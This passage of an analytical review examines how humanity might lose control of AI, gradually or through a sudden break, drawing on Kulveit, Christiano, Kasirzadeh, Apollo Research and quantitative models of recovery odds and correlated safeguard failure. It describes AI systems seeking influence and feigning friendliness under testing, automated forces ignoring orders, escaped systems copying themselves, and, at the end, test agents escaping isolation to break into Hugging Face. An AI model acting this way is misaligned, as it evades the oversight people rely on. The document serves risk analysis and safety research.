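Kulveit and colleagues think that societies recovered from past tyrannies because institutions depended on people, a dependence that AI could remove. Governments and economies that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed because they could not work without people. If machines did the work, an institution could fail people indefinitely and keep running. People would also lose their means of recovery, such as strikes, which work only if employers need workers, and mutinies, which need human soldiers.

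This argument is strongest if AI replaces people completely. If AI did 95 of every 100 tasks needed to supply electricity and people did the other five, a strike by those workers would still stop the supply. Once AI took over the last five, a strike would achieve nothing. In the wage model, pay similarly rises and then collapses. People could therefore keep much of their leverage through most of a gradual automation and lose it quickly near the end.

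Those who own the AI might keep control even if workers lost it. According to Mowshowitz, the economist Tyler Cowen's response to Kulveit and colleagues assumes that every AI system will have a human owner who controls it. Mowshowitz answers that many owners will make their systems autonomous, because those who insist on approving each decision will lose to those who do not. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that wealth does not guarantee power during rapid growth. The English landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. Owners can therefore lose power, although in this case they lost it to other people.

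*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an argument for permanent disempowerment must show both that people have lost their influence and that they will never again have realistic means of restoring it. Dependence on AI does not establish either. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to expect some loss of influence, but a weaker case that nobody could ever undo it. They write in their summary that disempowerment "would be global and permanent", but in their conclusion only that it could leave people unable to recover.

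### Whether "the point of no return" names a fact

The claim about language comes from a discussion under the 2020 post in which Kokotajlo proposed planning around the day people lose their ability to reduce the risk. Zack Davis, a commenter, agreed that the time to act comes before the disaster, but objected to treating the point of no return as a feature of the world rather than part of someone's plan.

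Davis used the example of a falling ball. A 1 kg ball gains 9.8 kg m/s of momentum every second, ignoring air resistance. A net that can hold 19.6 kg m/s can catch it up to 2 seconds into the fall, and a net that can hold 49 kg m/s can catch it up to 5 seconds in. The ball falls the same way in both cases. The deadline for catching it depends on the net, so nobody could work out the deadline first and then use it to decide how strong a net to buy.

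The point at which it becomes too late to regain control of an AI system also depends on how well a country has prepared. A country whose only option is to ask the developer to fix the system might be too late in March. One that had mapped its data centres and stocked up on backup power might have until the following year to regain control of the same system.

A point of no return can depend on who is acting and what they can do, and still be real. Once those are settled, the deadline is a matter of fact. Kokotajlo made a similar point in reply, saying he had always meant the point of no return to be relative to a "we", a group of people with some current influence over the future. A useful claim about the point of no return should therefore specify who is acting, what they can do and how much they would sacrifice.

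Davis also argued, more fundamentally, that influence over the future is so complicated that there is no reason to expect it to run out at an identifiable time. If it did, that would be a surprising discovery in need of explanation. In Davis's view, humanity lost some of its chances when OpenAI launched, some when Norbert Wiener did not set aside his other work in 1960 to work on the problem, and some when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection. Historians could date an AI takeover to the day, but they could not date the point of no return without many further assumptions. Another commenter took the idea further, arguing that if what people "could" do includes anything physically possible, there is no point of no return, since somebody could always type out the code for a friendly superintelligence.

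Kokotajlo responded to the historical examples by saying he measured the loss against the influence people have now. Even if they had far more five years ago, he said, the point of no return is when they lose most of what remains.

Suppose the point of no return is the date by which people will have lost 90% of the influence they have today. Whether that date stays fixed depends on how influence declines. If influence halves every year, the date is about 3.3 years away. Someone who checks again three years later will find it still 3.3 years away, so the date keeps moving and nobody reaches it. If influence instead holds steady until 2030 and then collapses, everyone who checks before 2030 gets the same date.

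A steady decline to zero gives a date that is almost as stable. If influence starts at 100 and falls by 10 a year, someone asking at the start gets year 9, and someone asking in year 5 gets year 9.5. Davis's doubt therefore applies to some gradual losses but not others. Whether a useful date exists depends on the shape of the decline, which is an empirical question.

Mowshowitz thinks the loss is probably at least partly a continuum, but that it still makes sense to speak of a point after which no plausible route to recovery remains. Kulveit and colleagues do not rule out such a point. Their research priorities include asking which "key thresholds or tipping points" would leave human influence critically compromised. They show how people could lose control without a sudden leap in AI capabilities, but not that the loss would have no decisive moment.

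### Hard and soft points of no return

In *AI Timelines and Points of No Return* (2025), Gabriel Alfour distinguishes two points of no return. The *hard* point comes when AI systems are powerful and intelligent enough to stop people from turning them off. The *soft* point comes when people no longer want to turn them off, for instance because the systems are too closely tied to the economy, the armed forces, geopolitics or romantic relationships. Alfour thinks the soft point is roughly as irrecoverable as the hard one and quite likely to come first.

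Recoverability could still look high at the soft point, because it describes what would happen if people tried to regain control. The soft point also combines two obstacles. People may be afraid to switch AI off because hospitals and banks would fail, or they may not want to because they are fond of it. Backup systems would help only with the fear.

One reader thought the soft point had clearly passed already. Another mentioned GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew when it released GPT-5 and then brought back for paying customers because the public liked it. Affection for a model can therefore reverse a decision to retire it. But OpenAI was choosing which products to sell, and a government facing a dangerous system would have much stronger reasons not to reverse its decision.

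A more serious objection is that political will comes and goes. Alfour had written that a single G20 country could once conceivably have made banning superintelligence a priority, but that this chance had passed. A commenter disagreed, arguing that China's leader might decide superintelligence had to be stopped and threaten war over it, or that voters in a democracy might elect a party opposed to AI after mass job losses. The commenter asked in what sense a lack of political will is a point of no return if that will can return.

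Alfour accepted that the wording had been poor. The soft point was meant to describe a time when AI interests have captured so much that no independent will to govern is left, rather than a time when nobody happens to want regulation.

This reply makes the idea easier to defend by narrowing it. A government that refuses to regulate AI this year has passed the soft point only if no later event could change its mind, and observers might not be able to tell at the time whether that is so. Alfour also needs to explain why the will to regulate could not return, since things like anger over lost jobs usually revive it. Kulveit and colleagues offer the best candidate explanation. If a government no longer needed its citizens' taxes, labour or consent, their anger would no longer have much effect on policy. The soft point would then come when citizens lost their leverage, however they felt about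 AI.

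## The view that slow weakening ends in a sudden break

Like Kulveit and colleagues, some writers expect people's position to weaken slowly, but they think people would lose control in a short crisis. Even a cyberattack, war or software failure that the same society would have survived ten years earlier could be enough, without any AI system being strong enough to defeat everyone.

Suppose a society's capacity to absorb shocks starts at 100 and falls by 5 a year. In year 5 it is 75, so a shock of size 50 would do serious damage, but people would recover. In year 12 it is 40, and the same shock would break the society. The loss would happen on one day even though the decline was steady. The size of the shock explains little by itself, since the same shock would have done no lasting harm seven years earlier.

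Writers often treat this view as a version of gradual loss. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) contrasts sudden loss of control, in which one superintelligent system takes over, with gradual loss, in which small disruptions build up until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. But in Chin's pathway for gradual loss, AI replaces workers, who eventually cannot afford to live, and there is no critical event. Jedlička also groups Kasirzadeh, the main defender of the idea of a sudden break, with Kulveit and colleagues.

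Chin's historical parallel, the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, fits the idea of a break better than the pathway does. US share indices fell and rebounded in less than half an hour, briefly erasing almost $1 trillion of market value. One large sell order started the fall, and automated trading programs, which had spread through the market over years, made it far worse. The parallel is limited because the market recovered almost at once.

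If slow weakening ends in a sudden break, better defences against particular shocks could prevent the loss of control, or at least delay it. In *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI*, Fortunato (2026) instead expects people to hand over one task after another, in which case there would be no crisis to prepare for.

### Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis

Kasirzadeh defends her *accumulative hypothesis* that smaller disruptions caused by AI gradually weaken society's resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". She compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor, and to the build-up of nuclear weapons. The nuclear comparison fits better because countries built their arsenals over decades but could use them within hours.

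The hypothesis changes which harms count as existential risks. Researchers usually treat disinformation, surveillance and job losses as social problems, separate from the risk of extinction. In 2023, for example, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that the concerns of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru were not "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh argues that such harms could together cause an existential catastrophe. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh uses Kasirzadeh's distinction to argue that the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's model of how humanity might survive AI is too simple because it leaves out the accumulative route.

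Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040, which she calls the "perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and loss of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

In her scenario for 2040, AI assistants help run homes, factories and cities. Faked content has made reasoned public debate nearly impossible, and people can no longer be sure that a private message comes from a friend. Criminals break into household devices and link them into networks that attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Democracies and dictatorships watch their citizens, who censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into American-led and Chinese-centred blocs.

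Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity, financial markets collapse and riots break out. Years of disinformation make it harder to restore order, and AI systems in healthcare and communications fail more often in the disorder. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

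The scenario shows how separate harms could worsen one another, but its trigger is too large to test the hypothesis. Kasirzadeh writes that a "modest perturbation" could be enough once society has become fragile, but an attack that blacked out three continents would be a disaster for a healthy society too. A smaller shock, or a comparison with the same attack on a healthy society, would show how much the earlier weakening contributed.

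The scenario also describes the collapse of civilisation more than the loss of control of AI. Nobody in it tries to shut down an AI system and fails, and the blackouts would presumably stop many of the machines that run AI. People would lose the ability to regain control mainly because no working government would be left to try.

### How the two pathways differ

Kasirzadeh's decisive pathway starts with a single misaligned superintelligence. Modern networks let it disrupt almost every part of the economy. It then acquires computing power, which helps it acquire more. In nature, a shortage of prey eventually limits the number of predators, but Kasirzadeh sees no similar limit on a superintelligence.

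Kasirzadeh's accumulative pathway begins with many ordinary AI systems that each cause local trouble. The trouble spreads only through certain groups of institutions, such as those that handle money or news. Over time, disruptions from different groups reinforce one another, and society gets worse at correcting them. She draws the decline as a jagged line because she expects partial recoveries.

The two pathways have clearly different causes, but in both the final loss of control could happen within days. A government that saw only the last week might not know whether it was facing a superintelligence or an ordinary attack on a fragile society.

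### Whether the collapse would be permanent, and whether anyone could predict it

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without causing human extinction or permanent collapse. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide.

This explains why a collapse might reach everyone at once, leaving no unaffected neighbours to help, but not why it would last. Most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes, the claim that AI could cause severe disruption is weaker than the claim that the damage would be permanent. Even Kasirzadeh's scenario ends with recovery being "extremely challenging" and irreversible collapse only a possibility. Her reply therefore fails to show that the collapse would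 be permanent, which is what matters most for an existential risk.

Another objection is that so many interacting harms would be too complex to track or predict, and the hypothesis would therefore be of little use. Kasirzadeh answers that the hypothesis's complexity is an advantage, because a model that includes the interactions can guide monitoring. Officials could watch for critical thresholds and signs of instability, and researchers could refine the model with simulations.

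This reply only partly succeeds. A danger can be real even if nobody can predict it, so the complexity is no reason to think the hypothesis false. But the objection was about whether the hypothesis is useful, and Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers don't yet know which signals would show that a society was near a threshold. She also leaves open where the thresholds lie. Someone who accepts the hypothesis therefore has a reason to build a monitoring system but doesn't yet have a design for it.

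### Christiano's slow failure and sudden breakdown

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) gives a better reason to think the loss would be permanent. It describes a slow failure that could turn into a sudden one.

The slow failure happens because trial and error works best on goals that are easy to measure. It is easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and easier to persuade voters than to help them work out what is true. As AI makes trial and error more powerful, companies, police forces and legislators get better at improving measured results but worse at serving the purposes behind them. Investors might still own shares in profitable companies while their advisers manipulate them into believing that their money is changing the world.

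People would correct the measures for a while, until doing so became too complicated for human reasoning. Many people would be getting richer, so informed people could honestly disagree about whether anything was wrong. Christiano thinks there might be no "discrete point" at which everyone recognised the failure.

The sudden breakdown also requires AI systems that seek influence. Christiano argues that training might produce such systems because doing well in training is a good way to gain influence. Tests could make the problem worse, since a system that wants influence would learn to seem friendly. Like Bostrom's superintelligence, these systems would cooperate as long as it benefited them, but there could be many of them spread through the economy, with none able to take over alone.

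Eventually people "could not recover from a correlated automation failure", in which many systems fail together. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack might then make a few systems misbehave. Their failures would worsen the disturbance, causing more systems to fail and frightened people to make further mistakes. Christiano expects the catastrophe to come during such a disturbance because that is when recovery would first become impossible. The society in the earlier example illustrates this, since everyday stress of size 10 would not break it until year 18, but a shock of size 50 could do so from year 10.

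On permanence, Christiano argues that powerful influence-seeking systems would remain after the crisis and that people probably could not get rid of them, so anyone trying to rebuild would face opposition. A commenter added that people would not merely become irrelevant, since by then any effective army would consist of robots. Christiano's argument is a stronger reason to expect permanence than interconnection is, but it requires AI systems to have goals of their own, which the accumulative hypothesis does not. Christiano presents it as an argument about what training might produce, and says that any precise account of a catastrophe is bound to be unlikely.

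He also describes a version with no visible catastrophe. Military leaders might give an order and find that their automated forces ignored it. They would panic and try to respond, but the response would fail in the same way. The leaders would discover suddenly that they had lost control, but they might have lost it long before they gave the order.

### Apollo Research's state of vulnerability

Stix and colleagues base their account on how organisations use AI. In this account, a *state of vulnerability* begins when an AI system has, or could obtain, enough capability, resources and access to cause loss of control. Access includes tools, such as an internet connection, and permission to use them. For example, an assistant might be able to open a social media site but not have permission to post there.

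Stix and colleagues expect competition to push organisations into giving AI systems more and more access, even if they start out cautious. A capable system might also gain access on its own, perhaps by exploiting security flaws.

Stix and colleagues compare the result to a powder keg that needs a spark, or *catalyst*. The catalyst could be misalignment or what they call a pure malfunction, a failure not caused by a wrong goal. In one harmless malfunction, older GPT models explained the word "distribute" when users asked what an obscure string of text referred to. Stix and colleagues argue that even if researchers solved alignment, nobody could rule out malfunctions in advance, because people often don't learn that a particular malfunction is possible until it happens.

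If a catalyst did not cause loss of control immediately, the loss might be *suspended* while an AI system accumulated resources or safeguards held it back. People might not know whether they were in this situation or what was keeping them safe. Stix and colleagues conclude that, without a guarantee against catalysts, "every deployment is a roll of the dice", because any change in a system's capabilities, permissions or surroundings could end the suspension.

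### Whether loss must eventually follow

Stix and colleagues think that most paths from a state of vulnerability eventually lead to loss of control. But even if every deployment carries some risk, loss is nearly certain in the long run only if that risk does not shrink fast enough. If every deployment carried a 1% risk, loss would be almost inevitable after enough of them. If the risk started at 1% and halved with each deployment, the chance of ever losing control would be only about 2%.

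Nobody knows which pattern is more realistic. Engineers may learn from each malfunction and make the next deployment safer. But a new model with wider permissions may fail in ways that earlier experience did not reveal, so the risk could even rise.

The argument also assumes too readily that a malfunction would lead to loss of control. Stix and colleagues are right that nobody can guarantee malfunctions will never happen, but most are minor and operators can contain many others. The relevant risk is that a serious one gets past every safeguard. Their definition makes this assumption easy to miss because it counts society as vulnerable only when a catalyst would be enough to cause the loss, so a society whose safeguards reliably contained malfunctions would not count as vulnerable.

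Stix and colleagues partly concede the point at the end of their argument, saying that people could, at least in theory, keep the loss in "perennial" suspension with several layers of testing, monitoring and emergency planning. This conflicts with their definition of suspended loss as one that will happen eventually, because a loss suspended forever never happens. Their advice to plan as though the loss were coming is a reasonable precaution, but it does not show that the loss is likely.

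### Russell's earlier transition

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, describes two transitions in podcast remarks that Gardels reports in *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* (*Noema*, July 2026). After the "loss-of-control transition", Russell says, AI systems achieve their objectives whatever people want and "we no longer have a say in what happens". He says an earlier transition, much harder to perceive, comes when the time left before the loss of control is shorter than the time needed to solve the control problem.

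Suppose researchers need 12 more years to learn how to control very capable AI, and such AI is 15 years away. They have three years to spare. If faster progress then cuts the 15 years to 8, they have passed the earlier transition, even though no system has misbehaved and daily life is the same. Russell says that most of the people he talks to think this transition has already happened, but the time needed and the time left are both very uncertain.

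In the words Gardels quotes, Russell describes the loss of control itself as still to come and says that "these are not sharp transitions", though Gardels writes as if Russell thought it had begun. Russell's account therefore supports only part of this view. He separates a hidden loss of time from a visible loss of control, but he doesn't say that a shock would connect them or that the final loss would be abrupt.

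People could also reverse the earlier transition and regain enough time if governments slowed AI development by ten years or researchers found a much quicker way to solve the control problem. Russell says the head of one AI company told him that governments would not step in until there was a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and that this was the best case. Such a disaster could serve as a warning if it came early, but a later one could trigger the sudden break. Christiano worries that a society good at stopping small failures might get no such warning.

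### Which moment is the point of no return

A society that becomes vulnerable has usually not yet passed the point of no return. Even if its people could no longer survive a crisis, they might still be able to prevent one or rebuild their defences before it came. Kasirzadeh's jagged line allows for such recoveries, and Stix and colleagues' advice depends on them. The date a society becomes vulnerable also depends on the size of the shock. The society in the earlier example becomes vulnerable to a shock of size 50 in year 10, but to a shock of size 30 only in year 14.

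The trigger is a better candidate, but it comes too early if responders can still contain the crisis, for instance by catching an escaped system before it has secured machines to run on. It comes too late if people had already lost any realistic chance to repair the weakness in time.

Russell's comparison of repair time with the wait for a large enough shock helps locate the point of no return, which comes when repairs would almost certainly take longer than the wait. Suppose such a shock has a 10% chance of arriving each year. A vulnerable society that needed five years to rebuild its defences would have a 59% chance of finishing in time, so it would be in danger but not past the point of no return. If it needed 30 years, its chance would be about 4%, and it would have passed the point of no return on the day it became vulnerable, perhaps decades before the shock.

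## How steady AI progress can cause either a sudden or a slow loss

The three views differ on how people's chance of regaining control would fall. Steady AI progress can lower that chance over many years or within weeks, depending on what recovery requires. Four simple models show how. Their numbers are illustrative, to keep the arithmetic easy, and are not forecasts. In each model, the sacrifice people would accept stays the same, so only the probability of success changes.

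### How much each advance matters

A 90% chance of recovery means odds of 9 to 1, and a 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. The natural logarithm of the odds, called the *log-odds*, is about 2.20 for a 90% chance and −2.20 for a 10% chance. A fall from 90% to 10% therefore lowers the log-odds by about 4.39.

If every doubling of AI capability lowers the log-odds of recovery by *m*, and capability doubles *g* times a year, the probability of recovery falls from 90% to 10% in 4.39/(*m* × *g*) years. With three doublings a year, this takes about 7.3 years if *m* = 0.2 and about 4.4 months if *m* = 4. AI improves at the same speed in both cases, but each doubling lowers the log-odds twenty times as much in the second.

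Even the slower decline would be easy to underestimate early on. The chance of regaining control would take four years to fall from 99% to 90%, then less than four more to reach 50%.

Nobody has measured *m* for real attempts to regain control. The closest evidence comes from *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which tested language models in four games where one model tried to get past another's supervision. It rated the players with chess's Elo system, in which the log-odds of winning depend on the gap between the two players' ratings. In a debate game, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at persuading judges. In a game about hiding malicious code, the attackers' ratings rose faster with general ability than the supervisors' did.

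These results suggest treating *m* as what an AI system gains from a doubling minus what people and their tools gain from it. If people and their tools gained more, *m* would be negative and the chance of recovery would rise. The games cannot provide a realistic value for *m*, since they are simple and the models misbehaved only because they were instructed to.

The meaning of "doubling" also depends on the measure used. The computing power used to train AI models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), so *g* would be about 2 by that measure. Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo scale but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. The same history can therefore be "steady progress" on one scale and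 not on another. In the model, only the product *m* × *g* affects the dates, so switching to a measure that doubles twice as often would leave them unchanged, with twice the *g* and half the *m*.

### Response time decides what counts as sharp

A decline is sudden, or a *sharp threshold*, when the fall from 90% to 10% takes less time than people need to get from the first usable sign of trouble to effective action. A 4.4-month decline would be a sharp threshold for a legislature that needed two years to pass a law, but not for an operator who could shut a system down within a week. Even the 7.3-year decline would be a sharp threshold for governments that needed eight years to act.

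The later a usable sign appears, the less time people have to respond. If the first one came when the chance of regaining control had already fallen to 50%, people would have 2.2 months in the faster case before it fell to 10%.

The time available to respond can also shrink while AI capability stands still. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause AI development while their stocks of chips keep growing. If the trailing country cheated at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. Two years later, with more chips, it would need 5.74 months. The other side would have less time to respond, so deterring cheating would take more monitoring. Once the catch-up time fell below 6.89 months, at about month 19, the monitoring would cost more than either country gained from the agreement. The agreement would thus stop being worthwhile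 on a definite date, even though response time had declined smoothly. That date depends on Gan's assumed costs and payoffs. Halving the cost of monitoring, for example, moves it to about month 32.

### When progress speeds up

Progress might not stay steady if AI took over AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that even a tenfold speed-up could fit a decade of AI development into one year. In the model, that would raise *g* from 3 to 30 and shorten every decline to a tenth of its length.

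| Fall in log-odds per doubling (*m*) | 3 doublings a year | 30 doublings a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7.3 years | 8.8 months |
| 1 | 1.5 years | 1.8 months |
| 4 | 4.4 months | 13 days |

A sharp threshold could therefore arise even if each doubling did little harm. Researchers call a rapid rise from roughly human-level AI to something far stronger a *takeoff*. Gan's calibration uses an 18-month takeoff from the AI Futures Project, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. On Gan's index, capability takes 15 months to reach the halfway mark and only three more months to cover the second half. Someone who extrapolated from the first year's pace would badly overestimate the time left.

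Ord thinks such a speed-up would probably have limits. Growth could head towards infinity only if the *generation time*, which is how long an AI system takes to help produce a better one, shrank towards zero. Ord thinks this very unlikely, since designing a better training run takes months and developing a new kind of chip-making machine can take decades. Ord considers it plausible that growth would climb from a human-driven rate to a much faster machine-driven one, stay there for a while and then level off. If so, the same *m* could produce a slow decline before the speed-up and a sharp threshold during it. Ord adds that bigger jumps between models would leave society without the chance to learn from harm done by AI of intermediate strength.

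*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) gives a reason to doubt fast takeoffs. In its simulations, when the remaining problems are easy, even an agent that acts at random soon finds something useful, and greater intelligence speeds up the work only 1.8 times. Intelligence helps much more when there are many uncertain possibilities to explore, but exploring them takes longer. A fast takeoff needs both a large speed-up and a short timescale, but a larger speed-up tends to come with a longer timescale. This argument is good for factories and laboratories, where experiments are slow, but weaker for software research, where a test may take minutes. It also concerns only *g*, and a high *m* could produce a sharp threshold without any takeoff.

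Preventing an explosion in AI capability would not guarantee that people stayed in control. In one example in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), developers move a growing share of AI labour from capability research to oversight (alignment, control and monitoring), just enough to turn an explosion into exponential growth. Oversight still ends up growing at half the rate of capability, because each advance in oversight is harder than the last. The ratio of oversight to capability then shrinks by a constant proportion each year. If that ratio determined the chance of regaining control, the loss would be gradual, but that link is an assumption. The result also depends on how fast oversight research gets harder, which nobody has measured well.

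### Losing one method after another

People would probably have more than one way to regain control of an AI system. Suppose they could cut its power, cancel its passwords and block its network traffic, and each method had a 50% chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%.

If AI progress defeats one method every two years, the chance falls to 75% in year 2, 50% in year 4 and zero in year 6. The methods are equally good, but each loss lowers the chance by twice as much as the one before, first by 12.5 points, then 25, then 50. For four years the decline looks manageable, and people might reasonably conclude that losing one more method would be no worse than losing the previous one.

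If all three methods shared a weakness and so always succeeded or failed together, the chance of recovery would be 50%, the same as with one method, and a single advance could reduce it to zero. Partial dependence would also limit the chance of recovery. If there were a 10% risk of a fault that disabled every method, such as the failure of a network that all the responders use, the chance could never exceed 90%, however many methods people added.

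*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) makes the same point about preventing failures. When ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if they fail independently, but 10% if they always fail together. Dung and Mai compared seven ways of aligning AI and found that three inexpensive ones, which all adjust a finished model using feedback from people or other AI, share almost all their weaknesses. Combining debate between AI systems with direct adjustment of a model's internal representations looks more promising because those two methods have different weaknesses. A sudden jump in capability could undermine most of the seven, so rapid progress could defeat several safeguards at once and make a fast decline faster still. Dung and Mai's comparison is theoretical and exploratory.

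Dependence on AI can also come from the tools people use. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers software that AI models write, defend and test. If the same kind of model does all three jobs, it may introduce a flaw, miss it when defending the software and never test for it. A recovery plan written and checked this way could have several layers that all fail for the same reason.

### Forecasts that hide a cliff

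A sharp threshold can look gradual in a forecast. Suppose recovery will go from nearly certain to nearly impossible in a single day, and a forecaster thinks that day is equally likely to fall at any time in the next ten years. Today the forecaster would give people a 90% chance of still being able to regain control in one year, 80% in two years and 50% in five, a decline of ten points a year. Averaging the forecasts of ten experts, each certain of a different year, would produce much the same decline.

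The same thing happens in models that include chance. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* treats the date of an intelligence explosion as random. Each run of such a model could contain an abrupt change even if the average over thousands of runs is smooth.

A smooth forecast is therefore not evidence for the gradual view. It would be more useful to ask forecasters how long the fall from 90% to 10% would take once it began. A forecaster could expect it to take a few days and still have no idea what year it would start.

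If people could tell that a collapse had not yet happened, the estimated chance of one within the next year would rise over time. A forecaster who starts at 10% should put it at 20% after five years without a collapse, because the remaining probability is spread over only five years.

### Small risks that add up

The last model concerns a society that is already vulnerable. If the chance of a trigger is 2% a month, the chance that none has occurred is about 78% after one year and 48% after three. The risk is the same every month and nothing has to weaken further, but the loss would still be sudden whenever it came.

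Engels and colleagues propose measuring this kind of danger by a "control half-life", the time it takes for the chance of still having control to fall to 50%. If each risky event has a probability *p* of ending in permanent loss of control, and such events happen at intervals of τ, the half-life is τ × ln(½)/ln(1 − *p*). For a 2% risk every month, it is about 34 months, and for a 2% risk every three months, it is more than eight and a half years. Taking a risk half as often lengthens the half-life about as much as halving the risk each time.

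The monthly risk could also shrink, as Stix and colleagues argue the risk per deployment could. Gan separates the danger of using a model, which accumulates each month, from the danger of training a stronger one, which depends on the gain in capability. Pausing training would stop only the second danger. Safety research lowers both, and in Gan's calibration a year of it cuts them to about 36% of their earlier level. If a 2% monthly risk fell at that rate, the chance of no trigger after three years would be nearly 80% instead of 48%. Gan chose the rate to match a scenario, so the calculation illustrates how much depends on learning but is not evidence of how fast people would learn.

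### What could make the decline sudden or slow

Copying could make *m* very large. Suppose responders must delete every copy of an escaped system and have a 99% chance of finding and deleting any one of them. They would succeed about 92% of the time with eight copies, but less than 8% of the time with 256. If the number of copies doubled every day, it would grow from eight to 256 in five days. The example assumes that copies are equally easy to find and that one survivor is enough to restart the problem, but it shows why the short period before an escaped system secures new machines matters so much.

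Contests with a single winner also magnify small differences. A side that won 55% of individual rounds would win a best-of-101 match about 84% of the time, so a slight advantage in each exchange could decide a long conflict. Like Bostrom, Hendrycks and colleagues think that a lead in AI could give one side lasting dominance.

Shared infrastructure can spread a local failure. Kasirzadeh cites research on networks in which the failure of one component overloads others, and notes that AI systems can also amplify errors by building on one another's output. If hospitals, banks and emergency services all depended on one cloud provider, a fault there could disrupt several of them at once, leaving fewer ways to respond.

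Varied defences have the opposite effect, since an advance that defeats one may leave others intact. Partial failures can also slow the decline by prompting repairs, but only if the decline leaves time for them. Suppose one limited failure a year leads to repairs that add 0.5 to the log-odds of recovery. In the 7.3-year case, the log-odds fall by 0.6 a year, so the repairs would offset most of that fall and stretch the decline to about 44 years. In the 4.4-month case, the same repairs would add less than a week.

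### Evidence from cybersecurity

Defensive use of AI could lower *m* or even reverse its sign. The best current evidence comes from cybersecurity, because an escaped system would probably have to break into computers, and responders would have to remove it from them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI may unpredictably shift the *offence-defence balance*, or which side has the advantage, since a tool that finds software flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders.

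The balance between attackers and defenders may depend on how much each side invests. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, summarise earlier work by Garfinkel and Dafoe, who found that extra investment tends to help attackers when both sides spend little and defenders when both spend a lot. An attacker needs only one flaw the defender missed, but a piece of software has a finite number of flaws, and a thorough enough defender could find them all. Progress could therefore hurt defenders at first and help them later, though new code complicates this by adding new flaws.

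*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) suggests that attackers have no automatic advantage. It describes contests in which AI agents attacked opponents' machines while defending their own. When a successful defence also had to keep services running, the difference between attack and defence was not statistically significant. The two sides may still be unequal, and a contest leaves out much of what makes real networks hard to defend.

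Evidence from real software is partly encouraging. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) examines Project Glasswing, which gave some large American technology firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that can find software flaws. Compared with Chinese and Russian firms without access, these firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, but the number exploited did not change. This suggests that defenders mostly found flaws that attackers had not yet discovered and did little to stop attacks already under way.

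Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is less optimistic. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that NCSC official Dave Chismon warned in September 2026 that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. By then, software makers had issued patches at record rates, but observers had not seen a comparable rise in attacks. In December, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* described a jump in what AI could do for attackers. That jump need not produce an equal jump in harm, but the earlier lack of a comparable rise in attacks offers little reassurance about what will follow.

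Average security may also be a poor guide to the risk. Murphy and Stone report that only 32% of British businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% used two-factor authentication. Because organisations differ so much, AI would probably overwhelm their defences at different times, and the total damage might grow gradually. But an escaped AI system would need only somewhere to run, so the worst-protected machines could matter more than the well-protected majority when people try to remove it.

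In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* described the present as a "defender's window", a limited time to strengthen protections before advanced attack tools become widely available. OpenAI has an interest in urgency because it sells AI to defenders, but the idea fits the evidence that early access helps. The idea also implies a possible sharp threshold. If the tools spread quickly, every organisation that had put off its repairs could become exposed within weeks, even if its defences had been falling behind slowly.

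## What incidents and historical cases show about the cost of regaining control

Nobody has yet had to regain control of an AI system that was fighting to keep it. The closest evidence dates from 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other companies' computers. People contained all of these incidents, though the worst caused a long delay to OpenAI's research. Evidence on harder cases is indirect and comes from an analysis of how the United States might stop an AI that had spread around the world, a chatbot that OpenAI struggled to retire, and countries that slid towards autocracy and turned back.

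### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, with some safeguards turned off so that the results would show the models' full ability. It ran the agents on machines that were meant to be isolated from the internet and from one another. Many agents got around both limits, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

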